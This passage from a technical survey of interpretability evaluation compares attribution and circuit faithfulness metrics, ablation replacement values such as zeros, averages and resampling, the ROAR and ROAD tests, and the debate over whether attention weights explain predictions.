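| all three | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

"Funny" ranks higher than "great" on comprehensiveness, because deleting "great" changes nothing while "love" is still there. But "great" ranks higher on sufficiency, because it adds more to the score on its own than "funny" does. Among pairs, "great, love" is the most comprehensive, but only a pair that combines "funny" with one of the other two words is fully sufficient.

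Chen and colleagues generalize this result to circuits by treating a network's connections as logic gates. In an OR gate, like the one formed by "great" and "love", any one input is enough. In an AND gate every input is needed, and in what they call an ADDER gate each input contributes separately, as "funny" does here. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains one input from each OR gate and all the inputs of the other gates. The smallest fully complete circuit contains every input of each OR and ADDER gate but only one from each AND gate. Searching for the smallest faithful circuit therefore tends to leave out the backup inputs of OR gates.

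### Attributions: right about single words or right about pairs

Removing one word at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.3, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) exactly predicts the effect of removing any one word. The Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). "Great" adds 0.5 if it joins the review before "love" and nothing if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the average contribution of "great" is 0.25.

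| Words removed | Actual drop | Predicted by (0, 0, 0.3) | Predicted by the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| love | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| funny | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| great, love | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| great, funny | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| love, funny | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| all three | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The single-removal attribution fails whenever "great" and "love" are both removed, and the Shapley values fail whenever only one of them is removed. As with the earlier film review, no fixed set of values could match every row.

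Which attribution has the lower infidelity depends, as Yeh and colleagues showed, on the removals that the researcher includes. Over the three single removals, the first attribution scores a perfect 0 and the Shapley values score 0.042. Over all seven removals, weighted equally, the figures are 0.071 and 0.036, so the Shapley values win. (Rates and totals coincide here, because each word changes by exactly 1.)

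Faithfulness correlation does not distinguish the two attributions. Both score 1 if the researcher removes one word at a time, but −1 if the researcher removes two, because both attributions give the smallest total to "great" and "love", the pair with the largest real effect. With two interchangeable words out of three, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so the change is more extreme than it would be in a larger model. But Bhatt and colleagues fix the number of features to remove before they calculate the correlation, so a single reported score would not show such a change.

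An attribution that is exact for single features can also be a poor source of rationales. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model whose score ranges from 0 to 20 and never falls when a feature is added. They compare three attributions, taking the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale. The attribution with zero infidelity produces the worst rationale by both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency is 19, meaning that the two features keep only 1 of the 20 points, compared with 13 and 14 for the others. Its comprehensiveness is 14, compared with 15 and 19. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first.

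The opposite kind of interaction appears in a credit example from the same paper. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently raise it by 3 and 2.5. The Shapley values assign 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice giving the two main reasons for refusal would name the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. Here the single-removal effects are a better guide for the applicant. In the film-review model, however, they are zero for "great" and "love", although together the two words account for more of the score than "funny" does.

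### Circuits: the same claim can pass inside the network and fail on the input

Suppose that the classifier has one internal unit that computes $\max(a,b)$ and another that passes on $c$. A researcher proposes the max unit as the circuit and ablates the other one. If the researcher sets the $c$ unit to zero, the score is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the circuit recovers 70% of the full score. Subtracting the score of the empty circuit, which is 0.2, gives a lower figure:

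$$\frac{0.7 - 0.2}{1.0 - 0.2} = 0.625$$

If the researcher replaces the $c$ unit with its average over reference reviews that all contain "funny", the average is 1, so the score stays at 1.0 and the circuit recovers 100%. This also holds after normalising, as long as some of the reference reviews contain neither "great" nor "love". Otherwise the empty circuit would also score 1.0, and the ratio would be 0 divided by 0. Removing the max unit instead leaves exactly the score of the empty circuit, so completeness is 0. The max unit is therefore a perfect circuit by the definition in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which also ablates with averages.

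Replacing an activation with its average is reasonable in itself. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant. But an average keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts, so they did not average over the IOI sentences themselves, in which one name always appears twice. In the film-review model, the constant part is the word "funny", which adds 0.3 to the score. The 100% is correct for reviews that all contain "funny" and differ in other ways, but it does not show that the classifier ignores the word.

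A rationale consisting of "great" and "love" amounts to the same claim about the input as the max circuit, that these two words account for the prediction. But deleting the rest of the review leaves a score of 0.7, so the rationale falls 0.3 short on sufficiency. This shortfall comes entirely from the replacement value. If the $c$ unit is set to zero, the circuit also gets 0.7, and if "funny" is replaced with its average instead of being deleted, the rationale loses nothing.

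A smaller change to the circuit shows that the two meanings of completeness are largely unrelated. Suppose the circuit contains the $c$ unit and the max unit, with the max unit's connection from "great" kept and its connection from "love" set to zero. This circuit recovers 100% of the score. Removing these parts from the full model instead leaves the score at 0.7 because of "love" alone, so the circuit's completeness is 0.625, when the ideal is 0. The attribution (0.5, 0, 0.3) likewise gives "love" no credit, yet it is complete in the attribution sense because its values add up to 0.8, the full difference from the baseline.

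Hanna and colleagues suggest that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. This holds here when removed parts are set to zero. Three sets of inputs ("great, funny", "love, funny" and all three words) recover the whole score, but only the full set is also complete.

Chen and colleagues propose searching for the missing connections in both directions. Most methods start with the intact model and remove connections, which detects "funny" but can miss "great" or "love". Starting from a fully ablated model and restoring one connection at a time raises the score by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so it detects all three. A connection detected only by restoring it belongs to an OR gate, and one detected in both directions belongs to an ADDER gate. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing circuits built from both directions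 did more damage than removing circuits of the same size built by removal alone. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so comparing their faithfulness scores would not have shown which was more complete.

### Swapping the unit for a lookup table

Now suppose an engineer replaces the max unit with a stored table of four entries. The entry for a review with neither "great" nor "love" is 0, and the other three entries are 1. The unit's output is the same as before in every test, so the classifier gives the same score for every combination of words, and every number calculated above stays the same, including the circuit's recovered performance.

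This is the desired result for feature attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom, implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. They argue that training may reach either version depending on its random starting point, and that this should not affect the explanation of a prediction. But a researcher who wants to know how the network works would care whether it compares two values or looks up a stored answer. Finding out would require testing the parts inside the unit, since treating the unit as a single component hides the difference.

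### How often real models behave this way

The film-review model shows that these disagreements can occur even with three inputs and no measurement error. It cannot show how common they are, because its redundancy is exact by design. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that redundancy is more likely when researchers study a narrow part of a model's behavior, as most circuit studies do. They suspect that the backup heads they found arose because training randomly switched off parts of the network, which favors models with backups.

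Language models contain a close counterpart of the max unit. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, trace it to softmax, the function that makes an attention head's weights add up to 1. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three words whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher removes the score for either of the first two words, softmax shifts its weight to the other and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher removes both scores. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient for such scores is close to zero even though the words matter, and report finding this effect, which they call attention self-repair, on all the inputs and language models they tested. They evaluate their corrected method on circuits using CPR and CMD, and on input attributions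 using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They describe both sets of scores as faithfulness.

*Sparse Transformer* comes closer to giving a rate. It extracts a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. The model gave its completion of each prompt a probability above 80%. In 14 cases the circuit reproduced at least 95% of that probability. But in 5 of the 16, more than a fifth of the probability remained after the circuit was removed, which suggests that other parts of the model could produce the same word. Sixteen prompts on one model built for interpretability research are too few for a general estimate.

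Chen and colleagues counted the gates in GPT-2 small, but the proportions depended on the search method. Testing connections one at a time found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while optimising them all together found far more ADDER connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many published circuits failed strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity, although a circuit can fail such tests for reasons other than redundancy.

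## What may stand in for the removed part

Every test so far has removed something, but the removed value usually has to be replaced with another. An image classifier needs a number at every pixel, and an attention head needs a value from every component that feeds it. The choice of replacement can determine the result. In the film-review model, the same circuit recovered 70% of the score when zeros replaced the rest of the model's values and 100% when averages did.

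### The off-distribution objection

Training shapes how a network responds to inputs like those in its training data. If an altered input is off-distribution, meaning unlike any of those inputs, the network's response may be a poor guide to how it handles normal ones. Its score might fall because the input is strange, not because information is missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classifier labelled 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for most of the right answers, and the original network failed mainly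 because it had not been trained on such images.

Much milder damage can have a similar effect. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted, blurred or averaged out randomly chosen pixels. The classifiers changed their predictions on some images even though most of the content was still visible.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their comparison into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If a map identifies the pixels that carry the information, these networks should do worse than networks trained on images with random pixels removed.

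Three common methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the same image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Averaging the maps without squaring them gave worse results than a single map.

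An experiment on a small artificial dataset shows what retraining corrects. Only four of the dataset's 16 features were informative, and the researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so a completely wrong ranking scored well. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

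Retraining produces a different network from the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, count it as a reason to doubt that retraining solves the problem. Suppose every positive film review contains both "great" and "love", and a classifier relies entirely on "great". An attribution that credits only "great" is exactly right. But a new classifier trained on reviews without "great" will learn to use "love" and be just as accurate, so ROAR will rate the attribution as poor.

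Hooker and colleagues reply that testing several levels of removal would reveal such redundancy, because accuracy drops sharply once every copy of the information is removed. This test would show that the data contain copies, but not which copy the original network used. A large drop under ROAR is therefore good evidence that a map found informative pixels, but the lack of one is weak evidence against the map. ROAR also scores whole methods, not single explanations.

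### Information in the shape of the hole

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified a new problem that retraining creates. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the researcher blanks out pixels on that side. A retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the blank area. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

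To find out how much the blank areas reveal in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which record the pixels that a map would remove but contain no image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it reached almost 80% accuracy for one method's masks, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. They explain the leak with an identity from information theory:

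$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask, $x'$ is the altered image, and $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another. The left side limits how well a retrained network can do. The test is meant to measure only $I(C; x' \mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixels. The term $I(C; M)$ is the information in the shape of the mask, and the last term offsets it only if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. When the researcher fills every gap with the same colour, the mask can be recovered, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of $I(C; M)$.

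To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four neighbours that share an edge each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them at once. Rong and colleagues call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

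They compared rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, where a correlation of 1 means identical order:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
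| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, one attribution method ranked last if the most important pixels were removed first, but best if the least important were removed first. The new filling removed that contradiction. It also made the ranking almost the same with or without retraining, so ROAD skips retraining and tests the original network. This cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

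These figures show consistency, but two tests can agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD share what it calls a blurriness bias. ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD as a check on leakage that ordinary insertion and deletion tests lack.

### Painting in another object

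Cohen and colleagues compared real attribution maps with random ones on four image classifiers. Deleting pixels separated the two poorly on all four networks. Filling them with the average colour separated the two poorly on the three convolutional networks, and blurring them did so on one of those three.

Cohen and colleagues blame the tests for that result, but the maps might be little better than random, as Hooker and colleagues concluded about several popular methods. The case against the tests is stronger for SmoothGrad, which all the usual tests rated best on the convolutional networks. SmoothGrad scatters its highlights over the whole image, and damaging scattered pixels changes a prediction even when the pixels are chosen at random.

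Their alternative uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to repaint the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of the image, with the classifier's second choice of label as the prompt. If the classifier's top guess is "cat" and its second is "dog", the model paints dog-like content into the highlighted area, and the map succeeds only if the prediction changes to "dog". A change to an unrelated label such as "jigsaw puzzle" does not count, though the usual tests would treat it as a success. Under this test, Grad-CAM or FullGrad beat SmoothGrad, and the real maps separated clearly from the random ones.

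The repainted images look natural, but the painted area adds evidence for another class, so the test no longer measures removal alone. The researchers stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often adds a new object. The score is also partly circular, because a changed prediction counts for more if the method under test highlights the repainted area in the new image. The researchers report that their rankings match people's preferences better than the usual tests do, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

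### One set of maps, four replacements

The breast-scan study shows how much the choice matters when everything else stays fixed. Poolpol and colleagues ran the deletion test by blocking patches from the network's attention computation, and also by painting over them with a value far below any in the test scans (black), a value far above them (white), or each scan's own minimum. Lower scores are better.

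| Method | Black | Scan minimum | White | Blocked from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's lead over a random order is 0.008 with black patches and 0.176 with blocked ones. A researcher who used only black patches would conclude that none of these maps was informative. The random row suggests that the lead is small with black patches because black squares, even in random places, lower the classifier's confidence so fast that a good map has little room to do better.

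The order of the methods is more stable than these gaps. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout rank highest in all four columns, and they sometimes swap places, but their confidence intervals always overlap. Poolpol and colleagues prefer blocking because it removes the patch entirely and needs no invented pixel value. However, blocking works only for transformers, and the classifier may not have learned in training to handle a scan with most of its patches missing.

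### Texts with words missing

Deleting words can leave a text unlike any real one, such as a review cut down to "great, love", even though it seems less drastic than painting over pixels because texts vary in length. The same objection applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, since both are measured by deleting words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that researchers usually state the objection badly. For a particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop in confidence. Asking what would have happened if the model had been familiar with texts altered this way means asking about a model with different training.

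Hase and colleagues argue that measuring a word's importance by swapping it for a placeholder never seen in training produces "socially misaligned" explanations, meaning that they convey something other than what people take them to convey. People expect an importance value to reflect what the model learned from data, but here it also depends on the model's response to the placeholder, which the data did not determine. That response comes largely from the random numbers the network started with and from its training settings. Suppose a classifier trained to rate the sentiment of single words rates "great" as 0.95 positive. The word looks unimportant if the model happens to rate the placeholder 0.9, but decisive if it happens to rate it 0.1.

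The remedy is to train on altered texts too. Each example in a batch is paired with a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5% to 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between ways of removing words. Without this training, those differences were large. Blocking words from attention or using the placeholder reduced accuracy the least, and replacing a word's numerical encoding with zeros was up to 10 points worse.

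The change in training also changes which explanations look faithful. The table shows results, in percentage points of the model's confidence, on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Anchors looks for a small set of words that almost always yields the same prediction. Local search, the researchers' own method, tries many sets of words and keeps the one that scores best.

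| Method | Sufficiency, standard training | Sufficiency, trained on altered texts | Comprehensiveness, standard training | Comprehensiveness, trained on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Lower sufficiency is better, so Anchors clearly beats LIME on the standard models but loses to it on the models given the new training. Most scores get worse after that training. Hase and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model's confidence goes to 0 or 1 on unfamiliar text, which lets a search find word sets that score well. They warn against preferring the standard models just because those models seem easier to explain.

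This approach has an advantage over ROAR because it tests the same model that does the task, and it can score a single explanation. It still requires control over training, so someone who wants to explain a model already in use would have to replace it first.

### Scores that rise while predictions stay the same

Hsia and colleagues show that the scores can improve greatly without the explanations getting any better for users. They wrap an ordinary classifier with a second network trained to detect whether the input is a normal review, a rationale on its own, or a review with its rationale deleted. The wrapper sends normal reviews to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations don't change. It reports full confidence in the predicted class for a rationale on its own, and zero confidence in that class for a review with its rationale deleted.

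On the ERASER film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of rationales taken from attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 out of 100. Sufficiency barely changed, because the classifier was already 86% confident on the rationales alone. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any non-random method had scored without the wrapper.

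The experiment shows that comprehensiveness can depend entirely on how a model treats texts that no user will ever give it. The two tests correctly measure the wrapped model's response to deletion, but that response is unrelated to how the model handles a real review. The experiment does not show that published scores are inflated to this extent, because nobody would build this wrapper by accident.

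### Six choices behind a circuit score

Circuit researchers have more to decide, because they can intervene anywhere in the network. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They list six choices:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or sparse features |
| Part to ablate | A component's whole output, one connection, or a full path from input to output |
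| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt (resampling) |
| Word positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Disrupt a normal run, or restore normal activations in a run on a corrupted prompt |
| Set to ablate | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Wang and colleagues got a faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit by ablating whole attention heads, although their hypothesis was about specific connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced ablated activations with resampled values instead of averages, and when they ablated at every word position.

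The score also depended on details that no hypothesis mentions. It rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average, and it was higher for sentences that open with the repeated name ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than for those that open with the other name. Even without the extreme outliers, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little across prompts, because very high and very low scores can otherwise cancel out in the average.

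The replacement can itself carry information, as in a circuit for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model by replacing activations with their averages, it picked the right sport a third of the time, which is chance. With resampling, which takes the replacement activations from another prompt, it was never right. The other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, and its activations pushed the model towards that wrong answer.

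The clearest case is a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler wrote from a known program. At each position, this X-Proportion model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x", so for "y, x, z, x, w" it gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. One connection runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the model uses only the position information from it. Resampling this connection doesn't change the output, because positions are the same for every input, so the circuit can leave it out. Setting it to zero instead erases the positions, so the circuit has to include it.

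Earlier researchers treated the circuit required under zero ablation as correct and graded search methods based on resampling against it, so the methods appeared to fall short. Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the circuit required under resampling and had all of them ablate connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Even when researchers know the program completely, the model has two "true" circuits, one for each replacement.

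### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A change in the scores would do little harm if the better of two circuits still scored higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms*. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, an effect they call context distortion. A circuit might then score higher because it performs well on the altered inputs, not because it is closer to what the model normally does.

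The experiment compared pairs of circuits of the same size. Each circuit's faithfulness score was calculated from the KL divergence on 100 prompts, with the removed part replaced by resampled values, averages or zeros. Its behaviour was then measured on 100 other prompts, mostly as the share of answers that matched the full model's. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaves worse.

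One experiment swapped some components of published circuits for others, without using a search method. For GPT-2 small's "greater-than" circuit, which completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling and 53.4% under zero replacement. In the pairs misranked under zero replacement, the better-scoring circuit behaved worse by an average of 25.5 points. Zero replacement was not always the worst choice. When the published IOI circuit was compared with an edited copy, the score misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean replacement and 3.9% under zero replacement.

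The other experiment used circuits that four search methods found for four tasks in pretrained language models. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss of behaviour, in points, from following the score in those pairs. Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep.

| Search method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
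| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The reversal rates of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling are less serious than they look. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one or two points means the preferred circuit got one or two more prompts wrong, so many of these pairs were nearly tied. Some reversals would occur even without context distortion, because a small shift in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. The researchers also tried scores based on differences in logits and in probabilities. In 144 of 15,948 comparisons, or just under 1%, all three scores favored a circuit that was worse by at least five points.

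To test whether context distortion was the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts. They kept both circuits fixed and used the full model's own activations to restore some of the signals that the ablation had replaced. In 96 of the pairs, some restoration corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. Fifty of the misrankings had occurred under resampling, and restoration corrected 49 of them. Even an activation from a real prompt can evidently disrupt a circuit that is processing a different prompt.

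That supports context distortion as a contributing cause, but 96% overstates its share, because the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, some covering 80% of the available groups, and needed only one to work. A similar search might also turn some correct rankings into wrong ones. Geng and colleagues call restoration a diagnostic rather than a better score, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute.

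The largest caveat is that Geng and colleagues measure a circuit's behaviour while resampling everything outside it, so their standard of better behaviour is itself an ablation test. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zero replacement and resampling rank circuits differently, and their method treats every difference as an error by zero replacement. In the X-Proportion model, the same method would give a circuit a lower score for including the position connection in place of another that helps under resampling, although zero ablation requires the position connection.

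### Is the replacement part of the question?

Miller and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise partly because researchers are asking different questions. They write, "The ablation partly determines the task." Someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should replace the removed part with zeros. To study only how the model picks the right name, they should use averages over similar sentences, which preserve the information that a name comes next. On this view, a circuit is faithful with respect to a set of prompts and a stated replacement, so a claim that omits the replacement is incomplete.

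This accounts well for the X-Proportion model and for much of the gap between zeros and resampling, but less well for the other cases. People evaluating a breast scan have no reason to care how the classifier responds to black squares darker than anything in its data. Changing the number of prompts in an average does not change the question being studied about GPT-2. This account also does not explain why a circuit can work on average but fail on many individual prompts under one fixed procedure. Some replacements help answer a question that researchers care about, and others only add noise, so stating the replacement makes a result reproducible but does not make it meaningful.

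Madsen and colleagues propose drawing that line with a requirement they call validity, which is that the altered states in a test must have occurred in the model's training. Hooker and colleagues had made a similar point about images, arguing that a filler counts as uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, built the condition into a language model, Steerling-8B. The model is trained to restore words hidden by a placeholder, with anything from none to all of the words hidden, so it learns to treat the placeholder as a sign that no information is available at that position. A word's importance is then the change in the output's logit when the placeholder replaces it. When they edit values inside the network, they keep them within the range observed in training.

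The loss in performance appears modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Hase and colleagues lost less than one point of accuracy. For anyone training a new model, this approach is the better solution to the problem of arbitrary fillers, because it removes the dependence on random starting values that Hase and colleagues describe and the model tested is the one in use.

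For existing models, the condition rules out most of the available evidence. Ordinary language models learn from intact text, so deleting words from their prompts would usually fail it. Circuit tests are even further from meeting it, because standard training never runs a network with 99% of its connections carrying activations from another prompt. Keeping each value within its normal range does not help much, because resampled activations are already within that range and Geng and colleagues still found that they distort the result. The condition also provides no way to choose between the two circuits of the X-Proportion model, because that model was never trained.

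Validity is also not sufficient. Hsia and colleagues trained the detector in their wrapper on the same texts that the tests use, namely rationales alone and reviews with the rationale deleted. The wrapped model therefore meets the condition as Madsen and colleagues word it, but its comprehensiveness scores still don't indicate how it classifies real reviews. Training on altered inputs makes a model's response to them predictable but doesn't ensure that the model processes them in the same way as the originals.

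## Whether matching outputs is enough or the mechanism must match

An ablation test compares outputs, whatever value replaces the removed part. A circuit that passes gives the same answers as the full model but may compute them differently. The fields disagree most directly about whether this difference matters. Under one standard, a faithful method must explain the film-review classifier and its lookup-table copy identically, and under another it must explain them differently.

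### Rules that require the same explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg found the first of these standards among the working definitions in NLP. Under this standard, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. One such pair is enough to refute a method. Confirming a method would require showing that every model that perfectly mimics the original gets the same explanation, and nobody can check every such model. Jacovi and Goldberg report the standard without endorsing it and leave its merits for later discussion.

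The implementation invariance axiom for feature attribution is similar, but it requires identical attributions only for networks that agree on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that doesn't depend on how the network is built. Ordinary gradients satisfy the axiom because, by the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes with an input is the same whether one calculates it directly or through any set of intermediate units. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation instead use ratios of finite changes between a baseline and the input. These ratios do not in general combine layer by layer as gradients do, so the attributions can differ between two networks that compute the same function. The axiom therefore rules out layer-wise relevance propagation, even though that method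 did best in Samek and colleagues' pixel tests.

The axiom applies only to models that agree on every possible input. Suppose that all 1,000 reviews in a test set contain either both "great" and "love" or neither. A classifier that reads only "great" and another that reads only "love" make the same 1,000 decisions, but they would disagree on any review with just one of the words. A method that credits "great" in the first and "love" in the second is right about both. This method doesn't violate the axiom, but it is unfaithful under the same-decisions rule if the rule is applied to the test set. In this form the rule is too strict even for someone who cares only about inputs and outputs.

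Mechanistic faithfulness requires an explanation to describe the procedure a model uses, even if another procedure would give the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses the example of sorting algorithms, which return the same sorted list by different procedures. An accurate description of one algorithm is false of another. A method must distinguish them to meet the mechanistic standard, but doing so breaks the same-decisions rule, under which models with the same outputs get the same explanation.

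The two standards do not conflict as long as each applies to its own kind of explanation. An attribution describes how the output depends on the input, so it cannot misdescribe the steps in between. Problems arise when people read one explanation as describing both the dependence and the steps.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights were an early case. Many language-processing models of the 2010s were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. An attention layer then gave each word a weight and passed the weighted sum of the words' numerical encodings to the part that made the prediction. A heat map of the weights looks like an explanation of which words mattered.

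Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a variety of language tasks. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. The weights often had no correlation with gradient-based importance. Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of a trained model fixed and searched for different weights on the same text. They could often find weights that focused on entirely different words and left the prediction almost unchanged.

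Different weights can produce the same output. Suppose a network encodes "great" and "love" both as 2 and every other word as 0. Weights of 0.9 on "great" and 0.1 on "love" give 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. Swapping the two weights also gives 2, but the heat map now highlights "love" more than "great".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had too much freedom in choosing weights, because weights picked for a single text might not be ones that any trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained entire models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the substitute weights did not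 perform as reliably as the learned ones, so the earlier experiment had not shown that attention is useless as an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg place this reply under the same-decisions rule, because it rests on finding models that predict alike and attend differently. But attention weights are part of the computation, so a method that shows one model putting 0.9 on "great" and another putting 0.9 on "love" correctly reports a difference in what the models do. By the mechanistic standard, the second model is therefore no evidence against the first model's heat map. The experiments do count against reading the heat map as a feature attribution. In the example, a reader who concluded that the prediction depended on "great" and hardly at all on "love" would be wrong, although the map correctly recorded the weights.

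### A substitute that memorises

Circuit researchers face the question of whether matching outputs is enough when they study a replacement model. These models are usually built from transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of one MLP and predicts the MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how one feature affects the next.

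Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, thinks the field underestimated the change from describing activations to describing computations. A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, so it is a valid description if its features are readable and reproduce the activation. A transcoder describes a computation, and it can have readable features and predict the right outputs while using a different mechanism from the model's.

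His demonstration uses a network that computes absolute values. Two units do this exactly for each input number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

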